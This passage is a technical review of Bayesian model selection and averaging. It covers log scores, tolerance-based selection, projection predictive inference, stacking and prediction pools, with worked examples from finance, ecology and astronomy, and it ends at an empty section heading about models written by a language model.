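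A second comparison used 85 measurements of how fast the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* grows at different temperatures. Under the log score, a model made of two straight lines beat a smooth curve by 16.1 nats with a standard error of 7.7, which just passes the rule of thumb. The smooth curve won at every tested value of $\beta$ above 1. Three of the measurements accounted for 21% of the difference between the models under the log score, compared with 5.3% at $\beta=2$.

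The third data set, a synthetic version of a forensic database, records 625 marks of wear on five shoe soles. Some of the models give practically zero probability to marks where the sole doesn't touch the ground. One mark was in such a place, which lowered these models' log score by roughly 500 nats and put them behind models that leave out contact with the ground. With $\beta$ above 1, the contact models ranked higher, because they predicted the great majority of the marks better.

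How heavily a score should penalize that one mark depends on the use of the model. If the model is meant to describe where wear usually occurs, a single exception matters little. But a forensic expert who relied on the contact model would call such a mark practically impossible, even though it had appeared on one of five shoes. The log score penalizes that mistake heavily, and a contact model that allowed a small chance of such marks would have avoided most of the penalty. Choi and colleagues advise reporting the comparison for several values of $\beta$, including the log score, rather than choosing a single best value. They also advise treating any change in the ranking as a sign that the choice of model depends on the choice of score.

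## Rules that accept a model close enough to the best

The model with the best held-out score may be ahead by too little to matter. In Gelman and Rubin's example with a million observations, estimating the mean beats fixing it at zero by a decisive margin but improves each forecast by only 0.00005 nats. Someone who finds the simpler model easier to use or explain could reasonably keep it. Statisticians have designed several rules that allow this, and each requires the user to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler model.

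### A reward for simplicity

Kadane and Dickey, building on Lindley (1968), ask which forecast to use rather than which model is true. Their analyst uses a single model, the regression on every variable, and judges all forecasts by its posterior distribution. The candidate forecasts use only some of the variables. A forecast's utility is minus its squared error, plus a reward for leaving variables out.

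With a flat prior, the best forecast from a subset $S$ of the variables has an expected squared error of

$$\left(1+\frac{r}{n}\right)\frac{\nu s^2}{\nu-2}+\frac{\mathrm{SSB}(S)}{n}.$$

Here $r$ is the number of variables in the full model, $\nu$ is $n-r$, $s^2$ is the estimated error variance, and $\mathrm{SSB}(S)$ is the increase in the sum of squared errors from dropping the variables outside $S$. The first term, which Kadane and Dickey call the "cost of doing business", is the same for every subset. The second is zero for the full set and almost always positive for any other, so without a reward for simplicity the full set is best. In general, anyone who may use a variable is also free to ignore it, so access to it cannot make the best available forecast worse in expectation. Kadane and Dickey infer that good economists who work with simple models must be getting some reward for simplicity.

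In the cement data, dropping variable 4 from Barbieri and Berger's best model adds 0.62 to the expected squared error of each prediction. A cement works would therefore do better without variable 4 if measuring it costs more than the extra error does.

Kadane and Dickey also tried a bell-shaped utility, which is highest for an exact forecast and falls to almost nothing for a large miss. Its width, $a$, reflects how rough a forecast can be and still be useful. If the user values a forecast 5% more when it comes from the simpler model, that model is the better choice as long as it raises the sum of $a^2$ and the forecast's error variance by no more than about 10%, since $1.05^2$ is about 1.10. If the larger model's error variance is 1 and the user needs great precision, so that $a$ is close to 0, the simpler model may add 0.10 to the variance. If $a$ is 2, it may add 0.51. Two people with the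 same data and beliefs can therefore rightly choose different models, and so can one scientist with two purposes.

The rule that the largest set wins without a reward has an exception. If the analyst gives a coefficient some probability of being exactly zero, the bell-shaped utility can favour a forecast that sets it to zero, because that forecast may be exactly right, while a compromise between zero and the estimate may be a little wrong whether or not the coefficient is zero.

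The rule's main weakness is that it computes every subset's expected loss under the full model. If the full model is badly wrong, the expected losses will be wrong too.

### An interval of negligible effects

Analysts who would rather test hypotheses can replace an exact null with an interval. Suppose a mean within 0.05 of zero is too small to matter, and individual observations have a standard deviation of 1. The null hypothesis is then that the mean lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and the alternative is that it lies outside that interval. The table uses a normal prior for the mean with standard deviation 1, and each hypothesis takes the part of that prior within its own range. The observed average is 0.01 in every row.

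| Observations | Bayes factor for a mean of exactly zero | Bayes factor for a negligible mean | 95% posterior interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 15 | −0.185 to 0.205 |
| 10,000 | 61 | 760,000 | −0.010 to 0.030 |
| 1,000,000 | $2\times10^{-19}$ | Over $10^{350}$ | 0.008 to 0.012 |

At 100 observations, the two Bayes factors are similar. Kadane and Dickey note that a Bayes factor for an exact null can approximate one for a narrow interval around it, and that how well it does so depends on the data. The approximation fails once the standard error is much smaller than the interval. At a million observations, the data show almost conclusively that the mean is not zero but is negligible.

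Even with an interval, the Bayes factor depends on the prior. If we widen the prior to a standard deviation of 10, the Bayes factor for a negligible mean after 100 observations rises from 15 to 154. If we instead apply Bayes's theorem to the whole prior, without first giving the two hypotheses even odds, the posterior probability that the mean lies within the limits is 38% under either prior. The Bayes factor is large mainly because the rival hypothesis puts most of its prior probability on means much further from zero.

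Estimation is less sensitive to this. The analyst can call the mean negligible if its 95% interval lies entirely within the limits, call it important if the interval lies entirely outside, and otherwise wait for more data. One hundred observations are too few to decide, since the mean could be four times the limit. Even if the sample average is exactly zero, the interval does not fit within the limits until there are about 1,540 observations.

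Kadane and Dickey object to intervals in general. Someone might defend the hypothesis that a mean is 10 by saying that they meant 9.95 to 10.05. That hypothesis is no longer certain to be false, but it is still extremely unlikely. A wider interval is more probable but represents the original model less well. The objection works against someone who still wants to claim that the original model is true. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether an effect is big enough to care about, provided that the limits come from the consequences, as the casino's limits of 0.456 and 0.544 did. But any interval has sharp edges, so the test above treats means of 0.049 and 0.051 as opposites, and means of 0.051 and 5 as the same.

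### Projecting a large model onto a smaller one

Doctors can estimate body fat from body measurements, but some of these take time and a tape measure. In *Advances in projection predictive inference*, McLatchie, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023) use 13 such measurements from 251 people to explain a four-step method of searching for a small set of variables that predicts nearly as well as the full set.

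1. Fit a reference model with all the variables and check it thoroughly. It should be a model that the analyst would happily use as it is.
2. Starting with no variables, repeatedly add the one that brings the smaller model's forecasts closest to the reference model's.
3. Use cross-validation to estimate how well the submodel of each size forecasts.
4. Choose the smallest size that comes close enough to the reference model.

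The second step relies on projection, which sets the submodel's parameters by fitting them to the reference model's forecasts. For each draw $\theta^{(s)}$ from the posterior of the reference model $M_*$, the projected parameters of the submodel $M_\perp$ are

$$\theta_\perp^{(s)}=\arg\min_{\theta_\perp}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tilde y_i\mid\theta^{(s)},M_*)\,\|\,p(\tilde y_i\mid\theta_\perp,M_\perp)\big).$$

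Ideally, the analyst would match the two models' averaged forecasts, but optimizing over all the draws at once is infeasible. Constantinos Goutis and Christian Robert in 1998, and Jérôme Dupuis and Robert in 2003, made the method practical by treating each draw separately. Juho Piironen and colleagues sped it up in 2020 by grouping similar draws, so that a search can use a few groups and the final projection can use many. For most standard regressions, the calculation is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit with the reference model's predictions in place of the data.

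Suppose that, for one draw, the reference model forecasts an outcome as $x_1+0.3x_2$ plus noise of variance 1, where both variables have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The closest submodel with only $x_1$ has a coefficient of 1.15, because $x_1$ carries some of the information in $x_2$. Its noise variance is 1.07, because the rest of $x_2$'s contribution becomes noise. On average, its forecasts diverge from the reference model's by 0.033 nats. A submodel with only $x_2$ diverges by 0.28 nats, and one with neither variable by 0.44.

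Using $x_1$ alone thus loses 7.5% of what the two variables explain. Dupuis and Robert set a maximum for this loss of explanatory power and took the smallest submodel within it. If several were equally small, they took the one that lost least, according to *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023). The coefficient of 1.15 is good for forecasting, but the effect of changing $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ fixed is 1. McLatchie and colleagues discuss this limit on causal interpretation.

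One advantage of projection over comparing the submodels directly is that only the reference model needs a prior. Vehtari and Ojanen point out that the submodels' parameters are decisions, like the choice of variables, so the analyst need not state beliefs about them. With a Bayes factor, a vague prior on a submodel's parameter can reverse the result, but projection uses no such prior. San Martini and Spezzaferri's criterion also compares candidates with a richer model, but it needs a prior for each candidate.

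Projection's other advantage is stability. Its search compares each smaller model's forecasts with those of the reference model, so noise in individual observations affects the search only through the reference model. With 13 measurements there are 8,192 possible subsets, and choosing the one with the best cross-validation score risks selection-induced bias. Projection uses cross-validation to compare only 14 sizes. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* compared these methods on simulated and real data. Projection generally forecast better than the most probable model or the most probable variables, and both of these typically did better than choosing by cross-validation score. Averaging over all the models generally gave the best forecasts, so projection is for people who need a smaller model.

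The analyst must still decide what "close enough" means. *Using reference models in variable selection* (2020) calls for the smallest submodel "sufficiently close" to the reference model's score, and the earlier comparison notes that what counts as acceptable may be somewhat arbitrary. The usual software suggests the smallest size whose score is less than one standard error below the reference model's. In a medical example in *Projection predictive variable selection for discrete response families with finite support* (2023), this rule suggested one variable with 30-fold cross-validation, but the analysts chose two because they put predictive accuracy ahead of simplicity.

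They were right to overrule it, because a standard error does not measure how large a loss must be to matter. In Gelman and Rubin's example, a one-standard-error rule rejects the fixed mean at both 100,000 and a million observations, although using it adds almost no loss per forecast. A limit on the loss per forecast would not become stricter as the data accumulate.

Projection also cannot improve on its reference model. The submodel is fitted to the larger model's forecasts, so it reproduces their errors too. McLatchie and colleagues therefore recommend checking the reference model carefully first, by testing its sensitivity to the prior, comparing data simulated from it with the real data, and examining its forecasts of held-out observations.

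### Log scores as data

Choi and colleagues, in the paper on likelihood as data, dispense with the reference model. Let $Z_{ik}$ be minus the log score of model $k$ on observation $i$. If the true distribution is $f_0$ and the model's is $f_k$, the average of $Z_{ik}$ over new observations is

$$\mu_k=\mathrm{KL}(f_0\,\|\,f_k)+H(f_0).$$

The last term, the entropy of the true distribution, is the same for every model, so the differences between the $\mu_k$ are differences in KL divergence. With $n$ observations and $K$ models, the scores form a table of $n$ rows and $K$ columns. The method treats each row as a data point, fits a multivariate normal distribution with a weak prior, and obtains a joint posterior distribution for the $\mu_k$. The scores are not normal, but this matters little in a reasonably large sample because the posterior uses only their averages and covariances. The covariances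 matter because, as in cross-validation, the difference between two models' averages can be much more certain than either average.

If a model has unknown parameters, the analyst estimates them from the same data. This makes the model look better than it is, so the method adds $d_k/(2n)$ to each score, where $d_k$ is the number of parameters.

A model is δ-optimal if its KL divergence from the truth is at most $\delta$ above that of the best candidate. The method looks for the simplest δ-optimal model and, if several are equally simple, for the closest to the truth among them. A tolerance of $\delta$ nats means little to most people, so Choi and colleagues rescale it with a "noise" model that captures no real pattern, such as a regression with no variables:

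$$\tau=\frac{\delta}{\mu_{\text{noise}}-\mu_{\min}},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ belongs to the best candidate. A τ of 0.1 means that the user will give up 10% of the improvement that the best candidate makes over noise.

On this scale, quasi-symmetry is acceptable for the men in 16 countries at any τ above 0.0035 if the noise model is that sons' occupations are independent of their fathers'. Unlike BIC's choice, this result would stay the same if the table covered more men in the same proportions.

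Comparing candidates with the noise model can also show that all of them are bad. When the coin is fair and the candidates are the 10% and 11% models, the better one loses 1.16 nats per toss on average, while a noise model that always forecasts 50% loses only 0.69.

### What the tolerance does to the galaxies

The paper's main example uses the velocities of 4,215 galaxies in the Shapley supercluster. Astronomers can model these velocities as a mixture of normal distributions, but they must choose how many components to use. As Choi and colleagues analysed larger subsets of the data, AIC, BIC and the ordinary posterior all favoured more components. With 4,000 galaxies, the posterior favoured between 10 and 25. As in the table of 16 countries, a large enough sample makes even a tiny improvement in fit outweigh the penalty for extra parameters.

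The new method compared mixtures with one to ten components. Its choices stabilized as the number of galaxies grew, and more than eight components were necessary only for a τ below 1%. An astronomer who can accept losing 1% of the explainable information therefore does not need 10 to 25 components. However, if a much better model were added to the ten candidates, the best achievable $\mu$ would fall, and mixtures that had been within the tolerance might no longer be.

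The method also did well on simulated data, where the truth was known. Choi and colleagues simulated data with six means (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0) and compared seven models that fixed different means at zero. The table shows which model the method should choose at each tolerance.

| δ | Approximate τ | Simplest acceptable model | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 55% | First two means nonzero | 0.33 |
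| 0.26 | 19% | First two, plus either the third or the fourth | 0.205 |
| 0.05 | 4% | First five means nonzero | 0 |

Over 50 data sets at each of three sample sizes, the method came closest on average to giving the right models a weight of 1 and the others 0. The ordinary posterior, AIC and BIC were competitive only at the smallest tolerance, where the right answer is the true model. This is unsurprising, because the right answers at the two larger tolerances depend on the tolerance, which these methods do not use.

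The tie in the second row needs care because equally good models can have very different posterior probabilities of being the best. In the paper's example, three models are equally simple and equally close to the truth, but one has much steadier scores than the others, whose scores tend to move in opposite directions. The posterior probability of being the best is then about 48% for each of the unsteady models and 4% for the steady one. To avoid this, the method multiplies two quantities. One is the posterior probability that the model's level of complexity is the lowest at which any model is δ-optimal. The other is the posterior average of $\exp[-n^{0.45}(\mu_k-\mu_{\text{best}})]$, where $\mu_{\text{best}}$ belongs to the closest model of the same complexity. If a model is farther from the truth than that closest model, the exponential tends to 0. If they are tied, the estimated gap shrinks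 like $1/\sqrt n$, slightly faster than $n^{0.45}$ grows, so the exponential tends to 1, but very slowly. If the gap is typically $1/\sqrt n$, the exponent is about −0.73 at 500 observations and still −0.5 at a million. Tied models therefore get similar scores in practice, but not scores near 1.

A study of 8,454 brook trout from streams in the eastern United States tried to estimate how many ancestral populations the fish came from. Evanno's method, a widely used rule of thumb, strongly suggested two. Choi and colleagues found that a model with two populations described the fish hardly better than a model with one, while a model with four achieved about 65% of the most complex candidate's improvement over noise. Evanno's method relies on a sharp bend in the fit as populations are added, and a bend can occur where the fit is still poor.

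The method assumes independent observations, accurate parameter estimates and scores with finite variance. If these assumptions fail, it can be unstable or overconfident. It also becomes slow with many candidates because it estimates a covariance for every pair, so it is not suited to searching through thousands of regressions.

### Priors that depend on the loss

Other proposals change only the models' prior probabilities. Cristiano Villa and Stephen Walker proposed in 2015 that a model's prior probability should reflect its "worth", which they measured by KL divergence from its rivals. They reasoned that leaving out a model matters most if no other candidate could replace it adequately. Of the three coins that land heads 30%, 55% and 60% of the time, the first is 0.127 nats from its nearest rival and the others are 0.005 from each other, so the 30% coin would get the highest prior probability.

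*Loss-based Objective and Penalizing Priors for Model Selection Problems* (Lee, 2023) instead derives the prior from the loss function. Under a risk equilibrium prior, every model has the same expected loss before any data arrive. Under zero-one loss, the expected loss of choosing a model is one minus its prior probability, so the only risk equilibrium prior gives all models equal probability.

Other losses lead to other priors. Suppose the loss is $a$ for each variable wrongly included and $2-a$ for each one wrongly left out. If a variable belongs in the model with probability $p$, the expected loss is $a(1-p)$ from including it and $(2-a)p$ from leaving it out. These are equal when $p=a/2$, so an equilibrium prior gives every variable that probability. Once the data are in, it is best to include each variable whose posterior probability exceeds $a/2$. With $a=1$ this gives Barbieri and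 Berger's median probability model, which is optimal for someone who wants to get as many variables right as possible, even if they have no interest in prediction.

Lee simulated regressions with 14 variables, six of which mattered, and 20 observations. The benchmark was the selection under $a=1$ with a matching equilibrium prior. When the loss changed to $a=0.7$ and the prior stayed the same, the selection differed from the benchmark on an average of 2.0 variables. When the prior also changed to match the new loss, the average difference fell to 0.5. With 1,000 observations, every combination of prior and loss gave nearly the same selection.

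Lee presents this stability as an advantage, but that is doubtful. Someone who chooses $a=0.7$ thinks missing a variable is almost twice as bad as including a useless one, and should want to include more variables than someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. The matching prior reduces each variable's probability from 50% to 35%, which cancels most of that preference.

Priors on models also make little difference in large samples, because their effect is fixed while the evidence grows. In Gelman and Rubin's example, prior odds of a million to one in favour of a zero mean would only delay the switch to a nonzero mean from about 117,000 observations to about 405,000. A prior can reflect the analyst's loss, but to accept a slightly false model, the analyst has to include the loss in the decision itself.

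### Who sets the tolerance

The main objection to all these rules is that the user chooses the reward, the limits of the interval or the tolerance. A researcher who wants to keep a favourite model can widen the tolerance until the model passes. Under the rule of choosing the most probable model, the researcher has no such number to adjust once the priors are fixed.

The reply is that zero-one loss is also a choice, and Lee quotes the standard view that the choice of a loss is inherently subjective. Choosing the most probable model sets the tolerance at zero, so a model that is wrong by 0.00005 nats counts as a complete failure. Vehtari and Ojanen add that zero-one utility does not determine which forecast to make with the chosen model. Kadane and Dickey conclude that there is "no alternative to an honest assessment of your utility function". They contrast this with estimation, where people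 can often avoid specifying a loss because a symmetric posterior gives the same best estimate under every sensible symmetric loss.

The choice of loss can matter a lot. Lee grouped 82 galaxies into clusters under a loss that penalizes both wrongly separating a pair and wrongly joining one. With the prior fixed, changing the relative size of the two penalties reduced the number of clusters from seven to three. Neither number is wrong, but when a paper reports one of them, readers also need to know the loss.

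The reply shows that nobody can avoid choosing a loss, but people can still choose one after seeing the results. Fixing the tolerance in advance helps if the use of the model is known. If it is not, Choi and colleagues recommend reporting which model is selected at each of a range of tolerances. They did this with 148 measurements and nine curves for how growth varies with temperature in *Prorocentrum minimum*, a plankton that can form harmful blooms. At a tolerance (τ) of 0.1%, the method favoured the most flexible curves, which have six or seven parameters. At 5% to 10% it favoured curves with four or five, and at 25% it favoured a three-parameter curve called Brière I. Two other three-parameter curves, the Gaussian and the Eubank, scored poorly at every tolerance tried, so biologists who disagree about the right tolerance can still discard both.

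## Combining models, or keeping the largest one, instead of choosing

Someone explaining a result may need a single model, even a slightly false one, but a forecaster can use several at once. The bookmaker with three coins got the best forecast by averaging all three. More generally, if one candidate is true and the posterior probabilities express the forecaster's beliefs, the model average is the forecaster's own distribution for the next observation. Because the log score is proper, no other forecast has a higher expected score under that distribution.

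This result depends on the priors as well as on the list of models. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) point out in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)* that averaging is optimal on average over the parameter values that the priors describe, but can do badly for any particular value. If no candidate is true, the weights still concentrate on the model nearest the truth, so averaging ends up selecting that model.

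### Stacking

David Wolpert and Leo Breiman developed stacking in the 1990s for point predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole forecast distributions. Their version chooses the models' weights to maximize the combined forecast's log score on held-out data.

1. Fit each model and calculate its leave-one-out forecast for every observation. With $n$ observations and $K$ models, this gives a table of $n$ rows and $K$ columns.
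2. Find the weights that give the combined forecast the best average log score over the rows.
3. Fit each model to all the data and mix their forecasts using those weights.

Write $p_{ik}$ for the entry in row $i$ and column $k$ of the table, which is the probability or density that model $k$ gave to observation $i$ without having seen it. The second step looks for weights that are not negative, add up to 1 and maximize

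$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(w_1p_{i1}+w_2p_{i2}+\dots+w_Kp_{iK}\right).$$

The sum over models is inside the logarithm, so the formula scores the mixture as a whole. A model that forecasts poorly by itself can still get a large weight if it forecasts well in the cases where the others do badly.

In the earlier example of the 40% and 60% coins, 516 of 1,000 tosses came up heads. Neither model has a parameter to estimate, so their leave-one-out forecasts are 40% and 60%. Stacking chooses the mixture that best predicts the tosses, with a weight of 42% on the first model and 58% on the second, which gives a forecast of 51.6% heads. Bayesian model averaging puts practically all the weight on the second model and forecasts 60%. If the coin is fair, the expected loss relative to forecasting 50% is 0.0204 nats per toss for model averaging and 0.0005 for stacking.

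Yao and colleagues tested averaging and stacking on data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidates were normal distributions with the same variance and means of 1 through 8, so none was true. As the sample grows, averaging converges to the model with mean 3, which loses 0.080 nats per forecast. Stacking converges to weights of about 62% on the model with mean 3 and 38% on the one with mean 4, and this mixture loses about 0.011 nats. Some loss remains because no mixture of the candidates reproduces the true distribution. Over 500 simulated data sets, stacking had the better average log score at all but the smallest sample sizes.

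They also added copies of the model with mean 4 to the list. After 15 observations that average exactly 3.4, the model with mean 3 is 4.5 times as probable as the model with mean 4, so five copies of the model with mean 4 together outweigh it. Copies do not affect the stacked forecast, because they add no new forecasts to mix. With 15 observations, averaging got worse as copies were added, and stacking hardly changed.

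In another experiment, 15 variables all affected the outcome, and each of 15 regressions used just one of them. Stacking forecast best. Averaging forecast better than any method that selected one regression, though its advantage disappeared in large samples. In a second version, the largest regression was true. Most methods found it, but averaging and selection by marginal likelihood did not, because the coefficients had vague priors.

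### Pools of stock-market models

Economists call a weighted mixture of forecasts a prediction pool. They usually set the weights as in stacking, except that each forecast uses only earlier data. In *Optimal Prediction Pools* (working paper 2009, journal version 2011), Geweke and Amisano compared pools with single models on 7,324 daily returns of the S&P 500 share index from December 1976 to December 2005. To forecast each day's return, they fitted each of six models to the previous 1,250 trading days.

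In the Gaussian model, the simplest, returns are equally variable every day. In the GARCH models, variability depends on recent returns. EGARCH lets rises and falls affect variability differently, and t-GARCH allows more extreme days. In the stochastic volatility model, variability follows a random process of its own, and in the Markov mixture the market moves between hidden states.

| Model | Total log score | Approximate posterior probability | Weight in the best pool |
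|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −10,570.8 | $10^{-544}$ | 0 |
| GARCH | −9,574.4 | $10^{-112}$ | 0 |
| EGARCH | −9,549.4 | $10^{-101}$ | 0.32 |
| Stochastic volatility | −9,460.9 | $10^{-62}$ | 0 |
| Markov mixture | −9,336.6 | $5\times10^{-9}$ | 0.26 |
| t-GARCH | −9,317.5 | Practically 1 | 0.42 |

The posterior probabilities treat the total scores as log marginal likelihoods. This is only approximately right, because the scores leave out the early data and old returns lose their influence on each model, but the gaps between the scores are so large that the approximation hardly affects the probabilities. Bayesian model averaging would use t-GARCH alone. The best pool gives EGARCH almost a third of the weight and scores −9,264.8, which is 53 nats better than t-GARCH. The best two-model pool scores −9,280.3 and does not include t-GARCH.

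A model's weight does not measure how much it contributes to the pool. Removing the Markov mixture, which has the smallest positive weight, lowers the pool's log score by 31 nats, while removing t-GARCH, which has the largest, lowers it by 16. The loss is smaller for t-GARCH because the other two models can partly replace it.

Geweke and Amisano also prove that the model with the best log score can have no weight in the best-scoring mixture. Suppose that forecaster A assigns a probability of 40% to what happens on each of two days. B assigns 10% on the first day and 100% on the second, and C does the reverse. A has the best total score, −1.83 against −2.30 for each of the others. But an equal mixture of B and C assigns 55% on both days and scores −1.20, and giving A any weight would lower that score.

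The weights in the table were calculated from the whole period, so nobody could have used them at the time. When Geweke and Amisano recalculated the weights every day from past forecasts, the score fell by only 3 nats, to −9,267.8. Equal weights on the three models in the best pool scored −9,265.6, slightly better than the daily recalculation. That comparison favours equal weights, since those three models were chosen with hindsight, but it suggests that most of the gain came from mixing dissimilar models rather than from tuning the weights.

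The pool predicts better than t-GARCH, but only modestly. Its lead of 53 nats is 0.007 nats per day, about 4% of t-GARCH's gain over the Gaussian model.

Durham and Geweke (2014), in *Improving Asset Price Prediction When All Models are False*, predicted asset returns with models based on daily returns, intraday returns and option prices. They first improved the models of each type and then pooled them, using only information available on the day of each forecast. The pool assigned higher probabilities than conventional models did to the returns that followed.

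### Using the full model

Stacking keeps the models separate, so they cannot share information. Yao and colleagues say keeping them separate is ideal only when the models have nothing in common, and even then they would rather fit one larger model that includes the others as special cases. Forecasters often avoid large models for fear of overfitting, and Riha and colleagues examined whether that fear is justified.

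Their first example has one explanatory variable and data with a noise variance of 1. The full model estimates the variable's effect and the simple model leaves the variable out. With 20 or 100 observations, they compared five strategies:

- Use the full model only if the Bayes factor in its favour is above 6.
- Use the model with the better leave-one-out score.
- Average the two models by posterior probability.
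- Stack them.
- Always use the full model.

On average, most strategies fell short of the better of the two models by less than the rule-of-thumb margin of 4 nats, summed over as many forecasts as there were observations. Within that range, the full model was the most consistent. Every other strategy forecast worse at some intermediate effect size, and selection by Bayes factor was the most prone to larger losses.

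A simplified calculation with 100 observations and a known noise variance shows why. The table gives each strategy's expected loss over 100 forecasts, in nats, relative to forecasts that use the true effect.

| True effect | Simple model | Full model | Bayes factor above 6 | Better leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
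| 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Estimating an unnecessary effect loses half a nat of predictive accuracy however small the effect is, while the loss from omitting a real effect grows with the square of its size. When the true effect is 0.3, the Bayes factor stays below 6 in about 45% of data sets, and the forecaster then uses the simple model.

Riha and colleagues note that a threshold of 6 amounts to a prior probability of about 86% that the effect is exactly zero. For someone who believes that, and whose prior for a nonzero effect is normal with standard deviation 1, the Bayes factor rule has an expected loss of roughly 0.1 nats, compared with 0.5 for always using the full model. The rule does badly for people who adopt the threshold by convention and study effects that are mostly small but real.

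### Priors that stay sensible as a model grows

The loss of half a nat is for one extra variable, and with dozens of variables the prior starts to matter. A common default gives each coefficient an independent normal prior with standard deviation 1. If the variables are uncorrelated and standardized, the signal, the part of the outcome that the model explains, has a prior variance equal to the number of variables. With 30 variables and a noise variance of 1, the analyst has in effect assumed that the model will explain about 97% of the variation in the outcome. Few analysts believe that, and most would not notice they had assumed it, because each prior looks harmless by itself.

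Riha and colleagues call a sequence of priors predictively consistent if the prior variance of the signal stays bounded and settles to a limit as the model grows. One way to achieve this is to put a prior on $R^2$, the share of the variation that the model explains, and divide the signal among the coefficients:

$$\tau^2=\sigma^2\,\frac{R^2}{1-R^2},\qquad \beta_j\sim\mathrm{normal}(0,\ \tau^2\phi_j),\qquad \sum_j\phi_j=1 .$$

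Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the whole signal and $\phi_j$ is variable $j$'s share of that variance. They used a prior on $R^2$ with a mean of one third. The expected signal variance then equals the noise variance, whether the model has 5 variables or 500.

With 100 observations and 30 correlated variables that all mattered, forecasts got worse as the model grew under the independent priors, but not under the $R^2$ prior. Logistic regressions, which forecast yes-or-no outcomes, gave the same result. The two priors did about equally well when the 30 variables were uncorrelated and explained at least half of the variation.

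In a harder test, only 15 of 50 variables had any effect, and a forward search added variables one at a time by leave-one-out score. With independent priors, stopping the search early sometimes gave better forecasts than continuing it. With the $R^2$ prior, using all 50 variables did not make forecasts worse. Projecting that full model onto fewer variables also produced small models that forecast very well, which helps when someone needs a short list of variables.

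They also fitted curves to 50 points that resembled yearly counts of drownings. Ordinary polynomials failed at high degrees. The explanatory variable ran from −3 to 3, and $3^{19}$ is more than a billion, so a normal prior on the coefficient of the 19th power allows absurd curves. A Gaussian process and a smoothed spline, which both limit how much the whole curve can vary, stayed accurate as they became more flexible.

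A prior that is good for forecasting can be bad for estimating one particular effect. Riha and colleagues simulated a randomized trial with 150 people and 100 background variables. The table shows the results when the model explained 20% of the variation and the treatment accounted for a fifth of that.

| Model and prior | How often the 90% interval contained the true effect | Typical error in the effect |
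|---|---|---|
| Treatment only | 92% | 0.27 |
| All variables, independent normal priors | 87% | 0.30 |
| All variables, one $R^2$ prior for everything | 12% | 0.61 |
| All variables, $R^2$ prior for the background variables only | 90% | 0.27 |

The single $R^2$ prior divides a fixed amount of signal among 101 coefficients, so it shrinks the treatment effect almost as if the treatment were another background variable. Giving the treatment its own prior removes the problem.

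Selection still helped when the true effects were very small or the priors put too much weight on implausible outcomes. Riha and colleagues therefore suggest reconsidering the prior if selection improves forecasts. A better prior had the same effect in Lotfi and colleagues' example with waves.

Their advice is sound for the problems they studied. But in most of their simulations the largest model contained the truth or came close to it, every data set had at least as many observations as variables, and all the models were additive. A forecaster choosing between two quite different theories, such as GARCH and a market with hidden states, may have no largest model to use and is better off pooling the two.

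### Noisy weights in small samples

Stacking estimates its weights from the data, and the estimates are poor when there are few observations. After ten tosses, the best mixture of the 40% and 60% coins puts all the weight on one of them unless exactly five tosses land heads, so stacking picks a single coin about three times out of four. The table shows the average loss in nats per later toss when the coin is fair.

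| Tosses seen | Model averaging | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.0005 |

Averaging starts with equal weights and moves away from them only as evidence accumulates, which helps at first and hurts later. Keeping the weights equal throughout would lose nothing, but only because these two coin models are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions.

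Yao and colleagues found that stacking was unstable in very small samples when the models had many parameters. In their experience, the fast approximation to leave-one-out forecasts is poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, proposes weights that should work at any sample size. They minimize

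$$\sum_k w_k\log w_k+\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{op}_k-\sum_i\log\sum_k w_k\,p(y_i\mid D,M_k),$$

where $\mathrm{op}_k$ is the optimism of model $k$, an estimate of how much better it scores on the data it learned from than it would on new data. The first term is smallest when all the weights are equal. The second penalizes models that overfit, and the third rewards a mixture that fits the observed data. Only the third keeps growing with the sample, so the method acts cautiously at first and approaches stacking later.

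Vassend combined six machine-learning methods on 12 public data sets, with 65 to 30,161 rows. The new weights had the best score on nine of them. Their average loss per prediction across all 12 was 0.337 nats, compared with 0.341 for stacking and 0.344 for weights calculated from each model's separate cross-validation score. Stacking did slightly better on the two largest data sets. In simulated regressions, the new weights also varied less from one data set to the next.

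Yao and colleagues combined 15 regressions, each using one variable, and found that stacking did better than every other method even in small samples. In Vassend's repeat of the experiment, weights based on each model's separate leave-one-out score did better than stacking when there were fewer than 100 observations. Vassend could not find the cause of the difference, so it is unclear how large a sample stacking needs.

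### Computing and explaining a mixture

Finding the weights takes little time once the forecasts exist. Geweke and Amisano computed the best weights for six models in 0.22 seconds, and the Stan project, which makes free software for Bayesian statistics, has a package that calculates stacking weights. Most of the time goes into fitting and checking the models. Estimating all the models and their weights together, as a single mixture model, is slower still. In one of Yao and colleagues' simulations, it took about 30 times as long as stacking and forecast worse.

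A mixture is also harder to explain. Yao and colleagues predicted which of 3,020 households using arsenic-contaminated wells in Bangladesh would switch to a safe well. Stacking gave most of the weight to a model with flexible curves for distance and arsenic level, but 9% to the simplest model, which is a special case of the flexible one. The simple model gets this weight because the flexible curve bends implausibly at very short distances, and mixing in the simple model flattens the bend. The 9% would make no sense as the probability that the simple model is true.

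Averaged coefficients have a similar problem, because a variable's coefficient means something different in each model, depending on which other variables the model contains. A health official who wants to know how much distance discourages people from switching would learn more from one carefully checked model.

### Models written by a language model

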